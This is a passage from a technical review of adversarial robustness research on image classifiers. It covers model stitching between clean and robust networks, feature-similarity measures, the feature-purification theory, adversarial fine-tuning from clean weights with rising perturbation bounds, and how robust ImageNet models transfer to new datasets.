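A clean network's last blocks work when joined to the front of a robust network, but its middle blocks do not. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this is because late layers group images by class. Their t-SNE plots of blocks 4 to 8 show the ten classes separating into clusters as depth increases, in both the clean and the robust network.

A short calculation shows how much easier clusters make the stitching layer's task. Suppose that, at a late cut, the images of class k lie close to a point aₖ in the front's features and close to a point bₖ in the features the back expects. The layer then only has to satisfy

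$$M a_k+v\approx b_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,10$$

Each output channel has ten conditions to meet and 513 adjustable numbers (512 weights and an offset), so an exact solution exists unless the ten points are arranged in a special way. At an early cut, each output channel has 65 adjustable numbers, and the same mapping has to work for every kind of edge, colour and texture in the dataset.

If a robust front also keeps attacked images close to the centre of their class, the clean back receives inputs much like the clean images it was trained on. M can still magnify the remaining differences, which is one reason to train the stitching layer on attacked images.

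The explanation predicts that late layers should be interchangeable even between networks trained on different datasets, if the networks have the same number of classes. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with ten digit classes. They attached the back of a clean SVHN network to the front of a CIFAR-10 network and trained the stitching layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained high when only the last few layers came from the SVHN network. The stitching layer could, for example, map the frog cluster to the region that the SVHN layers classify as 6, because training would count the output for "6" as the output for "frog".

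The reverse arrangement also worked, with the first layers coming from the other network and the stitching layer trained on the back network's dataset. In both arrangements, results were better if the network that matched the dataset was robust. These tests measured only clean accuracy, so they support the idea that late layers do a general sorting job but don't show that robustness survives a change of dataset.

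Balogh and Jelasity place the largest difference between clean and robust networks in the middle layers, where features are no longer simple but do not yet form clear class clusters. Stitching can't fully rule out that these layers are just hard to align with a linear map. But two robust networks can be aligned there, which suggests that the difficulty is related to how the networks were trained.

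### Compatible features can carry different information

If the layer needs only ten clusters that it can separate, as the cluster explanation holds, a successful late cut is very weak evidence of what the features represent. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and joined networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data to networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet. Even clustered random noise worked as a front.

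By then, Balogh and Jelasity had criticised their own earlier method in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). They trained ten clean ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested which layers of a network could best replace a given layer's features. Within the same network, the best match for a layer should be the layer itself, but stitching trained for accuracy identified it in only 63.75% of cases. Across different networks, it identified the layer at the corresponding depth in 35.28% of cases. CKA, the similarity index discussed earlier, identified the correct layer in 100% of cases within the same network and 96.11% across different networks.

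They argue that a stitching layer trained for accuracy can produce features that are unlike anything the back normally receives but that still lead it to the right class. An alternative, direct matching, fits the layer so that its output is as close as possible to the back's own features for the same image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\lVert T_\theta(f_{\le l}(x))-g_{\le l}(x)\big\rVert$$

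This method does not use the labels or the final prediction. Judged by the accuracy of the resulting network, it identified the same layer in every case and the corresponding layer of another network in 66.39% of cases.

The criticism applies to claims that two networks have similar features, and less to the question of transfer. If a network with a robust front and clean last blocks withstands a strong attack, it is robust, whether or not the clean blocks receive their usual kind of input. A failed stitch is also informative, provided the stitching layer was trained successfully. In the 2023 experiments, parts of clean and robust networks fit together, but this cannot establish that the networks recognise images in the same way.

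### Inputs that the front cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image x, they start from random noise and use inversion to make an image x′ that looks different from x but produces nearly the same features in the front network at the cut. They train the stitching layer on these new images and test it on ordinary ones. They also change the training target. In one version, the mixed network h learns to reproduce the complete network g's output for x′ by minimising the cross-entropy between h(x′) and g(x′).

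Suppose the front recognises cats only by a red pixel added to every cat photograph. Its x′ for a cat photograph can then be noise with a red pixel, since the front uses nothing else. An ordinary network g doesn't recognise a cat in this image. The stitching layer therefore learns to turn the front's "cat" features into g's response to the noise, and the mixed network will classify real cats differently from g. If both networks relied on ears and whiskers, x′ would have to contain them, and g would still recognise the cat.

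The target has to come from g for this to work. If the layer had to produce the original label "cat", it would receive the same features and the same target as in ordinary stitching, so the new images would make almost no difference. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. Besides g's output, they tried as targets g's features at the cut (direct matching) and its features at several depths from the cut to the last layer before the classifier.

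They also replaced accuracy with a measure of agreement. If g(x) and h(x) are the lists of class probabilities from the original and the mixed network, agreement is

$$\frac{g(x)\cdot h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)\cdot g(x),\;h(x)\cdot h(x)\big)}$$

If one network gives two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.6, 0.4), the numerator is 0.58 and the denominator is 0.82, which gives about 71%. Plain accuracy would not show this difference, because both networks favour the first class.

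The method passed a test much like the cat example, in which Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a front on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. This network did little better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Standard stitching to an ordinary network still gave high agreement at late cuts, but the new method gave agreement near chance. The new method lowered agreement less for a front that differed from g only in its random starting weights. In another test, the images had added pixels that neither network had seen in training. Standard stitching layers learned to use these pixels, and the new method greatly reduced this.

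Athanasiadis and colleagues then returned to clean and robust networks, using two of each. They trained the robust ResNet-18s on equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255, and fitted separate stitching layers for clean and for attacked images. Standard stitching made clean and robust networks look similar on clean images. With targets based on features, they also looked similar on attacked images. With g's output as the target, training the stitching layer on attacked images failed whenever the back came from a clean network.

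The new method revealed differences that standard stitching had missed. Agreement was highest between two robust networks and lower for pairs that included a clean network. The same pattern appeared for VGG-16 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and for two networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The results for the larger transformer are less reliable when g's output is the target, because the new method then failed to match that network to itself.

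These results correct the claim of similarity, but they don't contradict the finding that a robust front can keep a clean back robust. Agreement measures whether the mixed network responds like the network that supplied its back, and a clean network's responses to attacks are not worth reproducing. The test is also hard for any clean front, because images that match a clean network's deep features often still look like the starting image, as inversion showed, and the changes may be only noise to another network. A clean front could still supply useful features for real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to check a similarity measure against.

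### Similarity between robust networks

Researchers can also apply this idea without stitching, by comparing features directly. Jones, Springer and colleagues argued in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) that similarity indices overestimate how much networks have in common because different features tend to occur together in photographs. One network might recognise cats by their ears and another by their tails. Both respond to nearly every photograph of a cat, so their features correlate even though they detect different parts of the animal.

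To fix this, they compare the networks on inverted images. Jones describes the procedure in a post, *a better index of similarity*, with a toucan as the starting image and a cat as the target. Inversion through a network that detects tails gives the toucan a cat's tail but no ears, so a network that detects ears doesn't respond. The average similarity (CKA) between nine architectures was 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and much lower on inverted images.

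With adversarial training, however, the more robust a network was, the more its features resembled those of every other architecture, including less robust networks. Jones and colleagues infer that robust networks tend towards a common set of features whatever their architecture, because robustness rules out many of the solutions that clean training allows.

They also report an asymmetric overlap between robust networks and clean networks of many architectures. The overlap can be asymmetric because the result depends on which network produced the inverted images. A plausible explanation follows from Ilyas and colleagues' account of features. Images inverted through a robust network contain robust features, many of which a clean network also uses. Images inverted through a clean network can match its features with fragile patterns, to which a robust network is largely insensitive. The robust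 features would then be roughly a subset of the clean ones.

That would help explain why a clean back can work with a robust front more easily than a robust back can work with a clean front. A clean back already uses the kind of information a robust front provides, while a robust back attached to a clean front also receives many fragile features. But the comparison covered only the last layer before the classifier and did not measure the robustness of any mixed network, so it is only indirect evidence about stitching.

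Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed essentially the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* and applied it to ResNets and VGGs on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks of different architectures were also very similar. Similarity dropped when one network was clean and the other robust, even between ResNets, which otherwise resembled each other closely. A robust network can therefore share much with clean networks and still have more in common with other robust ones.

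Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested how general the result is. They used networks trained with ℓ2 bounds of up to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and up to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared the networks using CKA and three other similarity measures, one of which compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks' features.

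Similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets when inverted images were used. With ordinary images, it rose clearly only on the full ImageNet. On the other two datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure correlated significantly with robustness. So the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of measure.

The similarity measures disregard only shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. A stitching layer can correct for these differences and can also stretch some directions and suppress others, so two networks can be easy to stitch and still get a moderate similarity score. Such a score is therefore consistent with Balogh and Jelasity's success in joining two robust CIFAR-10 networks at any depth.

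Predictions did not converge either. If one network is 60% accurate and another 58%, they could give the same answer for up to 98% of images. Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks agreed far less often than such limits allow, and that their agreement on ordinary images decreased as robustness increased. Differences in the last features do not explain this. On ImageNet, three of the four measures gave even higher similarity for the images on which two robust networks disagreed. The fourth, the nearest-neighbour measure, gave slightly lower similarity, by less than one neighbour in ten.

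The remaining candidate was the classifier. Klabunde and colleagues removed the last layer of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on clean images for 30 epochs. The new classifiers agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers of either the robust or the clean networks did, except in pairs that included a poorly performing ResNet-18. They were less accurate on clean images, which would normally reduce agreement, and they lost some robustness. Klabunde and colleagues suspect that the original classifiers had too little time to converge, because the features they relied on became similar only late in training.

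## Adversarial fine-tuning that starts from clean-trained weights

Adversarially training the later layers can compensate for only a few frozen clean layers, but that doesn't show how much the clean filters would have to change to become useful. Adversarial fine-tuning tests this more directly by starting from a clean network, leaving every layer trainable, and continuing training on attacked images. If a short run with small weight changes makes the network robust, its clean features must have been close to robust ones.

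### Images as sums of a few features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, give a theory in which small changes are enough. In their data model, an image x is a sum of a few features plus random noise ξ:

$$x=Mz+\xi$$

The columns M₁ to M_d of the matrix M are the features, which are patterns of length 1 at right angles to one another. The vector z gives the amount of each feature in the image. Most of its entries are zero, so this is a sparse coding model. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of these amounts, y = sign⟨w*, z⟩, where w* contains the weights.

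The classifier is a network with one hidden layer. Leaving out some noise that the proof adds inside each neuron, its output is

$$f(x)=\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle w_i,x\rangle-b_i\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-\langle w_i,x\rangle-b_i\big)\Big]$$

Neuron i outputs zero unless its weights wᵢ match the image, positively or negatively, by more than the threshold bᵢ.

Clean training starts from random weights. A neuron that happens to start slightly closer to one feature grows towards it. However, each gradient step adds a multiple of the whole image to the neuron's weights, including all the other features in that image. These differ from image to image and mostly cancel out, but each agrees with the label slightly more often than not, so a trace of it remains. After clean training, a typical neuron has the form

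$$w_i\approx\alpha M_j+\sum_{j'\ne j}\beta_{j'}M_{j'},\qquad |\beta_{j'}|\ll\alpha$$

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture because it contains a little of almost every feature. It hardly affects the response to a clean image, which contains only a few features. But a perturbation can contain a tiny amount of every feature, each with the sign that does the most damage.

### How ten thousand tiny components add up

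Suppose there are 10,000 features and every image contains 100 of them, each with a size of 0.1. In an image labeled +1, 55 of its 100 features are positive and 45 are negative, and these counts are reversed for the label −1. The network has one neuron per feature, with a threshold of 0.05. A pure neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the rest. A mixed neuron also has a weight of 1 on its own feature, but has a weight of 0.005 on each of the other 9,999.

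The attack can change the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε = 0.04, less than half the size of a single feature. For an image labelled +1, it reaches this limit by subtracting 0.0004 from every feature, since 0.0004 × √10,000 = 0.04. This lowers a pure neuron's response by 0.0004 and a mixed neuron's response by 0.0004 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.005), or about 0.02. The larger drop happens in all 100 active mixed neurons at once.

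| Classifier | Output on the clean image | Output after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pure neurons | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Mixed neurons | 1.00 | −1.04 |
| Linear sum of all features | 1.00 | −3.00 |

A positive output means the correct label. The network of pure neurons withstands every perturbation of this size, because even the best attack lowers its output by only 0.4. The mixed neurons do better on the clean image, which is why clean training produces them, but the attack makes their output negative. The linear classifier also fails, because it has no thresholds to remove tiny changes. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's proof that no training method can make linear classifiers, or some other simple models, robust in their setting.

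We can use the same numbers to see how adversarial training can remove the mixture. In units of the step size, the average clean update to a neuron adds 0.01 in the direction of the neuron's own feature, which agrees with the label in 55% of the images that contain it and disagrees in 45%. The update adds about 0.0001 in each of the other directions. On attacked images, the perturbation subtracts 0.0004 from each amount, so the neuron still gains 0.0096 of its own feature but loses 0.0003 of each of the others. The mixture therefore shrinks while the neuron's own feature remains, which is the purification in the paper's title.

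Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training in this model produces a network that small perturbations can fool. Adversarial training then makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size, even though the training attack takes only one gradient step.

### How far the weights move

To test the idea on CIFAR-10 networks, Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights at three points: at random initialisation, after clean training, and after adversarial training. Their measure is the cosine between two weight vectors, ignoring its sign:

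$$\theta(w,w')=\frac{|\langle w,w'\rangle|}{\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert w'\rVert_2}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point along the same line. Two unrelated vectors with several hundred entries usually have a value below 0.1.

If purification is the right description, the random initial weights should have a cosine of perhaps 0.2 or less with both the clean and the adversarially trained weights. The two sets of trained weights should have a cosine of perhaps 0.8 or more with each other. Allen-Zhu and Li plot their measurements and report that most neurons follow this pattern. They conclude that clean training has already found most of each robust feature.

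However, the cosine is a poor measure of how similarly networks behave. In the example above, a mixed neuron and the corresponding pure one have a cosine of 0.89, yet only the pure neurons withstand the attack. So weights can be close even if clean and robust networks produce very different features for the same image, as Cianfarani and colleagues found. When adversarial training continues from the clean weights, the cosine is also high partly because a short run with small steps cannot move the weights far.

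The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The network has only one hidden layer, the features are orthogonal and occur independently, and the result holds only when the number of features is very large. Most importantly, any feature present in an image must be larger than the permitted perturbation. Under this assumption, every useful feature is robust by itself, and the network is fragile only because its neurons mix features. Purifying a neuron would not make it robust if its main feature were one of the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The theorem cannot establish how common such neurons are, so finding out requires experiments on real images.

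### Clean, robust and random starting points

The cleanest comparison is a small study by Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*. They trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, either on clean images or with PGD, and then retrained the last layer, the last 18 layers or the whole network on CIFAR-10, again either on clean images or with PGD. PGD training used a perturbation bound of about 8/255, and half the images in each batch were clean and half were attacked. The table covers the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

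| Starting weights | Layers trained on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All | 83.9% | 36.1% |
| Clean | All | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Robust | All | 82.6% | 41.3% |
| Clean | Last 18 | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Robust | Last 18 | 81.3% | 39.1% |

Davchev and colleagues emphasise that starting from robust weights gave 5.2 points more robust accuracy than random weights. But starting from clean weights gave 3.1 points more than random weights, so most of the benefit did not require adversarial training on CIFAR-100. The paper reports only one result per setting, and a difference of two or three points could partly be chance. The results at least show that starting from clean weights was no worse for robust accuracy than starting from random ones.

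Starting from clean-trained weights worked only when the earlier layers could change too. With the first 38 layers frozen, robust accuracy was 1.0%, consistent with the later experiments that froze clean-trained front layers. So the early clean filters needed some adjustment, but fine-tuning could adjust them starting from their clean-trained weights.

The choice of starting weights did not make up for a weak training attack. When Davchev and colleagues replaced PGD with a single gradient step, the fully retrained networks had 1.8% robust accuracy starting from clean-trained weights and 1.5% starting from weights trained with the same single-step attack.

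### Ten epochs of fine-tuning

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, made starting from clean weights a practical method by training fully trained clean networks on adversarial images for only ten epochs. The learning rate starts low to preserve what the network has learned, then rises, and finally falls quickly to limit overfitting. They tested the networks with twenty-step PGD, at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet. The two columns of results give clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

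| Dataset | Adversarial training from scratch | Fine-tuning from clean weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.25%, 45.84% | 88.15%, 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62%, 20.5% | 68.15%, 23.29% |
| ImageNet | 68.0%, 45.0% | 69.5%, 43.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fine-tuning improved both clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points, but took 32 hours, compared with about 280 for full adversarial training.

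On the CIFAR datasets, the claimed speedup of 8 to 10 times applies only if a clean-trained network is already available. Fine-tuning took 486 minutes, compared with about 5,000 for full adversarial training of the same architecture on CIFAR-100. The 486 minutes cannot include clean training, which took about 750 minutes by itself. Counting both phases, the method is about four times as fast as full adversarial training.

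These comparisons don't show that the clean weights caused the higher robust accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues attribute much of it to the learning-rate schedule, which limits overfitting. The CIFAR-10 baseline also had a slightly different architecture, and a network trained from random weights and stopped at the right time might have beaten it too. Jeddi and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, but all their final networks were adversarially trained, and PGD usually overstates the robustness of such networks by only a few points.

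Two further comparisons change only the clean training, so they are better evidence about clean features. For CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues added 500,000 images to the clean phase only, and robust accuracy rose from 51.7% to 52.8%. For ImageNet, they started from a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with roughly a billion additional images. After the same ten epochs on ordinary ImageNet, clean accuracy was 74.5% instead of 69.5%, and robust accuracy was 50.5% instead of 43.0%. Better clean features evidently improved the results of adversarial training.

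Some later methods routinely start from clean weights. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), all the main models with a convolutional first stage start from a clean classifier. One small model, trained with a two-step attack, reached 47.5% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks after 50 epochs and 49.5% after 300. Most of the robustness therefore came in the first 50 epochs, but the network kept improving for much longer than ten epochs. *Ignition Phase* (2025) likewise proposes a phase of clean training to speed up adversarial training.

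### Pre-training on attacked images

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) took a less favourable view of clean starts in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They adversarially trained a Wide-ResNet on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and then fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR for five epochs. This pre-training raised robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255 from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. When they adversarially trained only a new last layer, robust accuracy was still 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100.

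The gain did not depend on ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. In a smaller network, removing 153 related classes from the pre-training data lowered robust accuracy by only about one point.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that pre-training without an attack "does not provide substantial robustness", but they give no figures. This seems to conflict with the 51.7% that Jeddi and colleagues later obtained from a clean start, using the same architecture and bound. The fine-tuning probably explains the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs at a low learning rate, which suits a network that is already robust and only has to learn new classes. Fine-tuning a clean network must also remove its fragile features. Jeddi and colleagues trained for twice as long and raised the learning rate during training.

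Even so, 57.4% is well above 51.7%, or 52.8% with the additional clean images. The datasets and schedules differ too much to attribute the whole gap to adversarial pre-training. Davchev and colleagues used the same source images for both starting networks and found that the robust one did only 2.1 points better.

### When a clean start delays learning

CIFAR-10 is a relatively easy test, with ten distinct classes and 50,000 training images. On harder tasks with fewer images, starting from clean-trained weights can fail completely. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six clean-trained networks on five such datasets, including Caltech256, which covers everyday objects, and two sets with much more similar classes, one of 196 car models and one of 100 aircraft variants. They gave each network a new, random last layer and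 trained all of its weights for 50 epochs. The attack was one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

The networks learned the new tasks badly when the perturbation bound ε was fixed, as it usually is. Even at ε = 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. At ε = 8/255, most of the networks reached only a few per cent clean accuracy on the aircraft dataset.

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rose in the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning at ε = 4/255, it didn't pass 5% until around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on the car dataset and after epoch 30 on the aircraft dataset. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy (correlation above 0.9). This doesn't prove that the delay is the only cause, since a network that learns a task slowly may also find it harder for other reasons. Ngnawé and colleagues leave the question open.

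Their loss curves suggest that, during the delay, adversarial training may discourage the network from using its features at all. For about the first 20 epochs on the cars, the clean loss was nearly as high as the adversarial loss. This happens when a network gives almost the same answer for every image, because an attack can then change little. By contrast, a clean network that starts using its fragile features on a new task immediately has a very high adversarial loss.

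*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial fine-tuning, warns that findings about training from random weights do not necessarily apply to training from pretrained ones. The fixed bound, for example, comes from adversarial training from scratch, so it may not suit fine-tuning.

### Raising ε gradually

If the delay is the problem, the network should learn the task first and meet the attack later. Ngnawé and colleagues call their version epsilon-scheduling. In epoch t, the training bound is α(t) times the final bound, where

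$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. For a final bound of 8/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, with perturbations of about 2.6/255 in epoch 20, and with the full 8/255 from epoch 37.

They also started from adversarially pretrained networks, so we can compare the two starts under both schedules. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, at ε = 4/255. Each cell contains clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

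| Dataset | Clean start, fixed ε | Clean start, rising ε | Robust start, fixed ε | Robust start, rising ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.27%, 61.54% | 89.41%, 61.45% | 85.20%, 67.11% | 87.92%, 66.89% |
| Cars | 69.60%, 43.20% | 88.90%, 57.70% | 86.10%, 68.40% | 88.40%, 63.90% |
| Aircraft | 7.60%, 4.50% | 78.40%, 38.00% | 78.30%, 62.00% | 80.20%, 49.70% |

On the aircraft dataset, raising the perturbation bound during training gave a network with 78.40% clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training at full strength from the start had given an almost useless one. Both schedules left every layer trainable and used the same data and final objective, so the earlier failure was one of optimisation, and the clean weights were a usable starting point.

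The robust start still led to more robust networks. Comparing the better schedule for each start, its advantage in robustness was 5.6 points on Caltech256, 10.7 on the cars and 24 on the aircraft. Clean accuracy on the aircraft was almost equal, at 78.40% and 78.30%, so the clean-start network had learned the task just as well. But it apparently could not gain as much resistance to attack from a few thousand aircraft photographs as adversarial pre-training had provided.

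A large clean dataset can sometimes outweigh this disadvantage. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned a ConvNeXt from CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions. With a fixed bound of 4/255, its clean accuracy on the cars was only 2.80%. With the rising bound, it reached 90.90% clean and 74.10% robust accuracy, which is more robust than the adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt under either schedule. On the aircraft, it reached only 50.70%, below the 62.00% from the robust start. So robust pre-training is not always necessary, and its value depends on the task and on what data the clean network was trained on.

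The perturbation bound has to rise slowly. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from clean images to the full attack, accuracy fell sharply and didn't recover unless the clean phase was very short. Drawing a random bound for each epoch also failed on the harder datasets, because large perturbations came too early. Raising the bound steadily over all 50 epochs worked almost as well as the main schedule.

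At 4/255, the fixed bound gave higher robust accuracy than the rising bound in 9 of 30 combinations of network and dataset, mostly on the easier tasks. Ngnawé and colleagues also introduce a measure that averages accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target, and the rising bound scored higher on it in every combination. This average includes accuracy on clean and weakly attacked images, where the rising bound helps most. The main results use a single ten-step attack, with some AutoAttack tests for one network.

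Changing the task at the same time as the training method may also add to the difficulty. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on attacked web images while keeping CLIP's original objective of matching images with text. The resulting model averaged 35.61% robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 across all test datasets and attacks, clearly outperforming the usual method of fine-tuning on labelled classes. Because this bound is so small, the result is weak evidence about robustness at 4/255 or 8/255. But it is consistent with the idea that clean features are easier to make robust while the network still uses them for the task they were learned on.

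### Modified or replaced?

Clean features seem close enough to robust ones for adversarial training to modify them instead of starting again. The strongest evidence is that better clean pre-training led to higher robust accuracy after identical adversarial fine-tuning. The quality of the original features should have mattered little if fine-tuning had replaced them. The aircraft networks also support this view, because they kept most of what they had learned in clean training under a gradual attack but lost it under an abrupt one.

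The purification theory would explain this, but the experiments do not show that the changes consist of removing a dense mixture. Neither Davchev and colleagues nor Jeddi and colleagues measured how far the networks' weights moved, so a network could have kept some filters, rebuilt others and reached the same accuracies. The changes must also reach well below the last layers. It would be useful to track each layer's weights and features as ε rises, and to check whether the networks that fall short on the aircraft still contain dense mixtures or depend on features that are themselves fragile.

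## Robust extractors on new tasks and inside vision-language models

In 2020, two research groups found that adversarially trained networks can be better starting points than clean ones for new tasks on ordinary photographs, such as recognising birds, cars or food, even though adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet. This matters to the many people who reuse a pretrained network and never test it under attack. Later researchers put a robust image encoder inside a finished vision-language model without retraining the language model.

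### Clean accuracy on twelve new datasets

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained each of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both on clean images and adversarially, with ℓ2 bounds from 0.01 to 5. They then transferred the networks to 12 smaller classification datasets, using only clean images, by either training a new linear classifier on frozen features or fine-tuning every weight. The table gives the clean accuracy, averaged over ten runs, of the best clean network and the best robust one on eight of the datasets.

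| Dataset | Frozen features, clean | Frozen features, robust | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
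| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With frozen features, the robust network was ahead on all 12 datasets, although by less than a quarter of a point on Flowers, Pets and a texture dataset. Full fine-tuning shrank most of the gains, presumably because a network that can change all its weights depends less on its starting weights. The robust network was then ahead on nine datasets, level on Cars, and behind by less than 0.2 points on Flowers and Pets.

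### How robust the best networks were

Salman and colleagues chose the perturbation bound ε separately for each dataset. With frozen features, the best ε was 3 for the two CIFAR datasets but at most 0.25 for the other ten, and 0.01 for several of those. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.01, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of a grey level, so training against it can hardly produce useful resistance to attack.

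Adversarial training with a bound of 3, the bound Engstrom and colleagues used for visualisation and inversion, lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.80% to 62.83%. With frozen features, this robust network was also less accurate than the clean one on nine of the 12 new datasets. But when Salman and colleagues shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image, and enlarged it again, the robust network was more accurate on all 12.

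| Dataset | Original images, clean network | Original images, ε = 3 | Shrunken images, clean network | Shrunken images, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 36.46% | 46.45% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 37.10% | 13.85% | 22.98% |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 87.43% | 56.55% | 78.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 79.63% | 94.81% |

Shrinking removes fine detail, so the clean network's advantage on the original photographs must come largely from that detail. Salman and colleagues explain this with a task in which two classes differ only in the brightness of one pixel, by an amount d. A clean network can separate the classes however small d is, but a robust network has learned to ignore changes smaller than ε, so it cannot separate them when d is below ε.

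Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of about 7 by 7, which multiplies the ℓ2 length of any difference between two images by about 7. A difference of length 1 between two CIFAR images therefore grows to about 7, well above a bound of 3. In a photograph that was already large, a difference of length 1 stays below the bound. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy for how fine the distinctions in a dataset are, and they don't treat the experiment as conclusive.

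The gains in the first table also depend on the widest network, which is four times as wide as ResNet-50. Going from clean training to ε = 0.01 raised its frozen-feature accuracy from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.04% to 69.26% on Food. With the same change, ResNet-50 rose from 79.61% to 82.12% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 65.49% to 65.39% on Food. Such a small perturbation seems unlikely to add ten points, so some other difference between the training runs may be responsible. On six of the ten datasets other than CIFAR, ResNet-50 gained less than one point over clean training even with the best ε.

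Networks seem to benefit more from extra width when adversarial training is stronger. On CIFAR-100 with frozen features, ResNet-50 and its two wider versions had accuracies of 57.94%, 60.14% and 57.68% after clean training, and 79.43%, 80.61% and 81.08% after adversarial training with ε = 3. Salman and colleagues found on other datasets too that clean networks levelled off or got worse as they widened, while robust ones kept improving.

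### Few training images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, asked how much training data the new task needs. They took a clean ImageNet ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 bound of 3, then fine-tuned the last three blocks and a new classifier on random subsets of six datasets. The robust source was about 18 points less accurate on ImageNet than the clean one. Each table cell gives clean accuracy on the new task, first for the clean source and then for the robust source. SVHN contains house numbers and KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters.

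| Training images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.49%, 51.89% | 23.5%, 37.9% | 34.29%, 51.76% |
| 800 | 74.2%, 78.68% | 49.17%, 71.19% | 63%, 79.67% |
| 3,200 | 83.77%, 87.56% | 74.31%, 85.55% | 81.42%, 89.68% |
| 25,600 | 93.93%, 94.92% | 92.24%, 94.36% | 97.01%, 97.52% |
| All | 95.36%, 95.86% | 95.33%, 96.02% | 98.07%, 98.35% |

The robust source gave the biggest advantage on the digits and characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. It was 22 points ahead when trained on 800 house numbers, but less than one point ahead with the whole training set. However, all six datasets consist of small images that Utrera and colleagues enlarged for the ResNet, and Salman and colleagues found robust features most useful under these conditions. The results therefore don't show that the robust source would have the same advantage with a few hundred large, detailed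 photographs.

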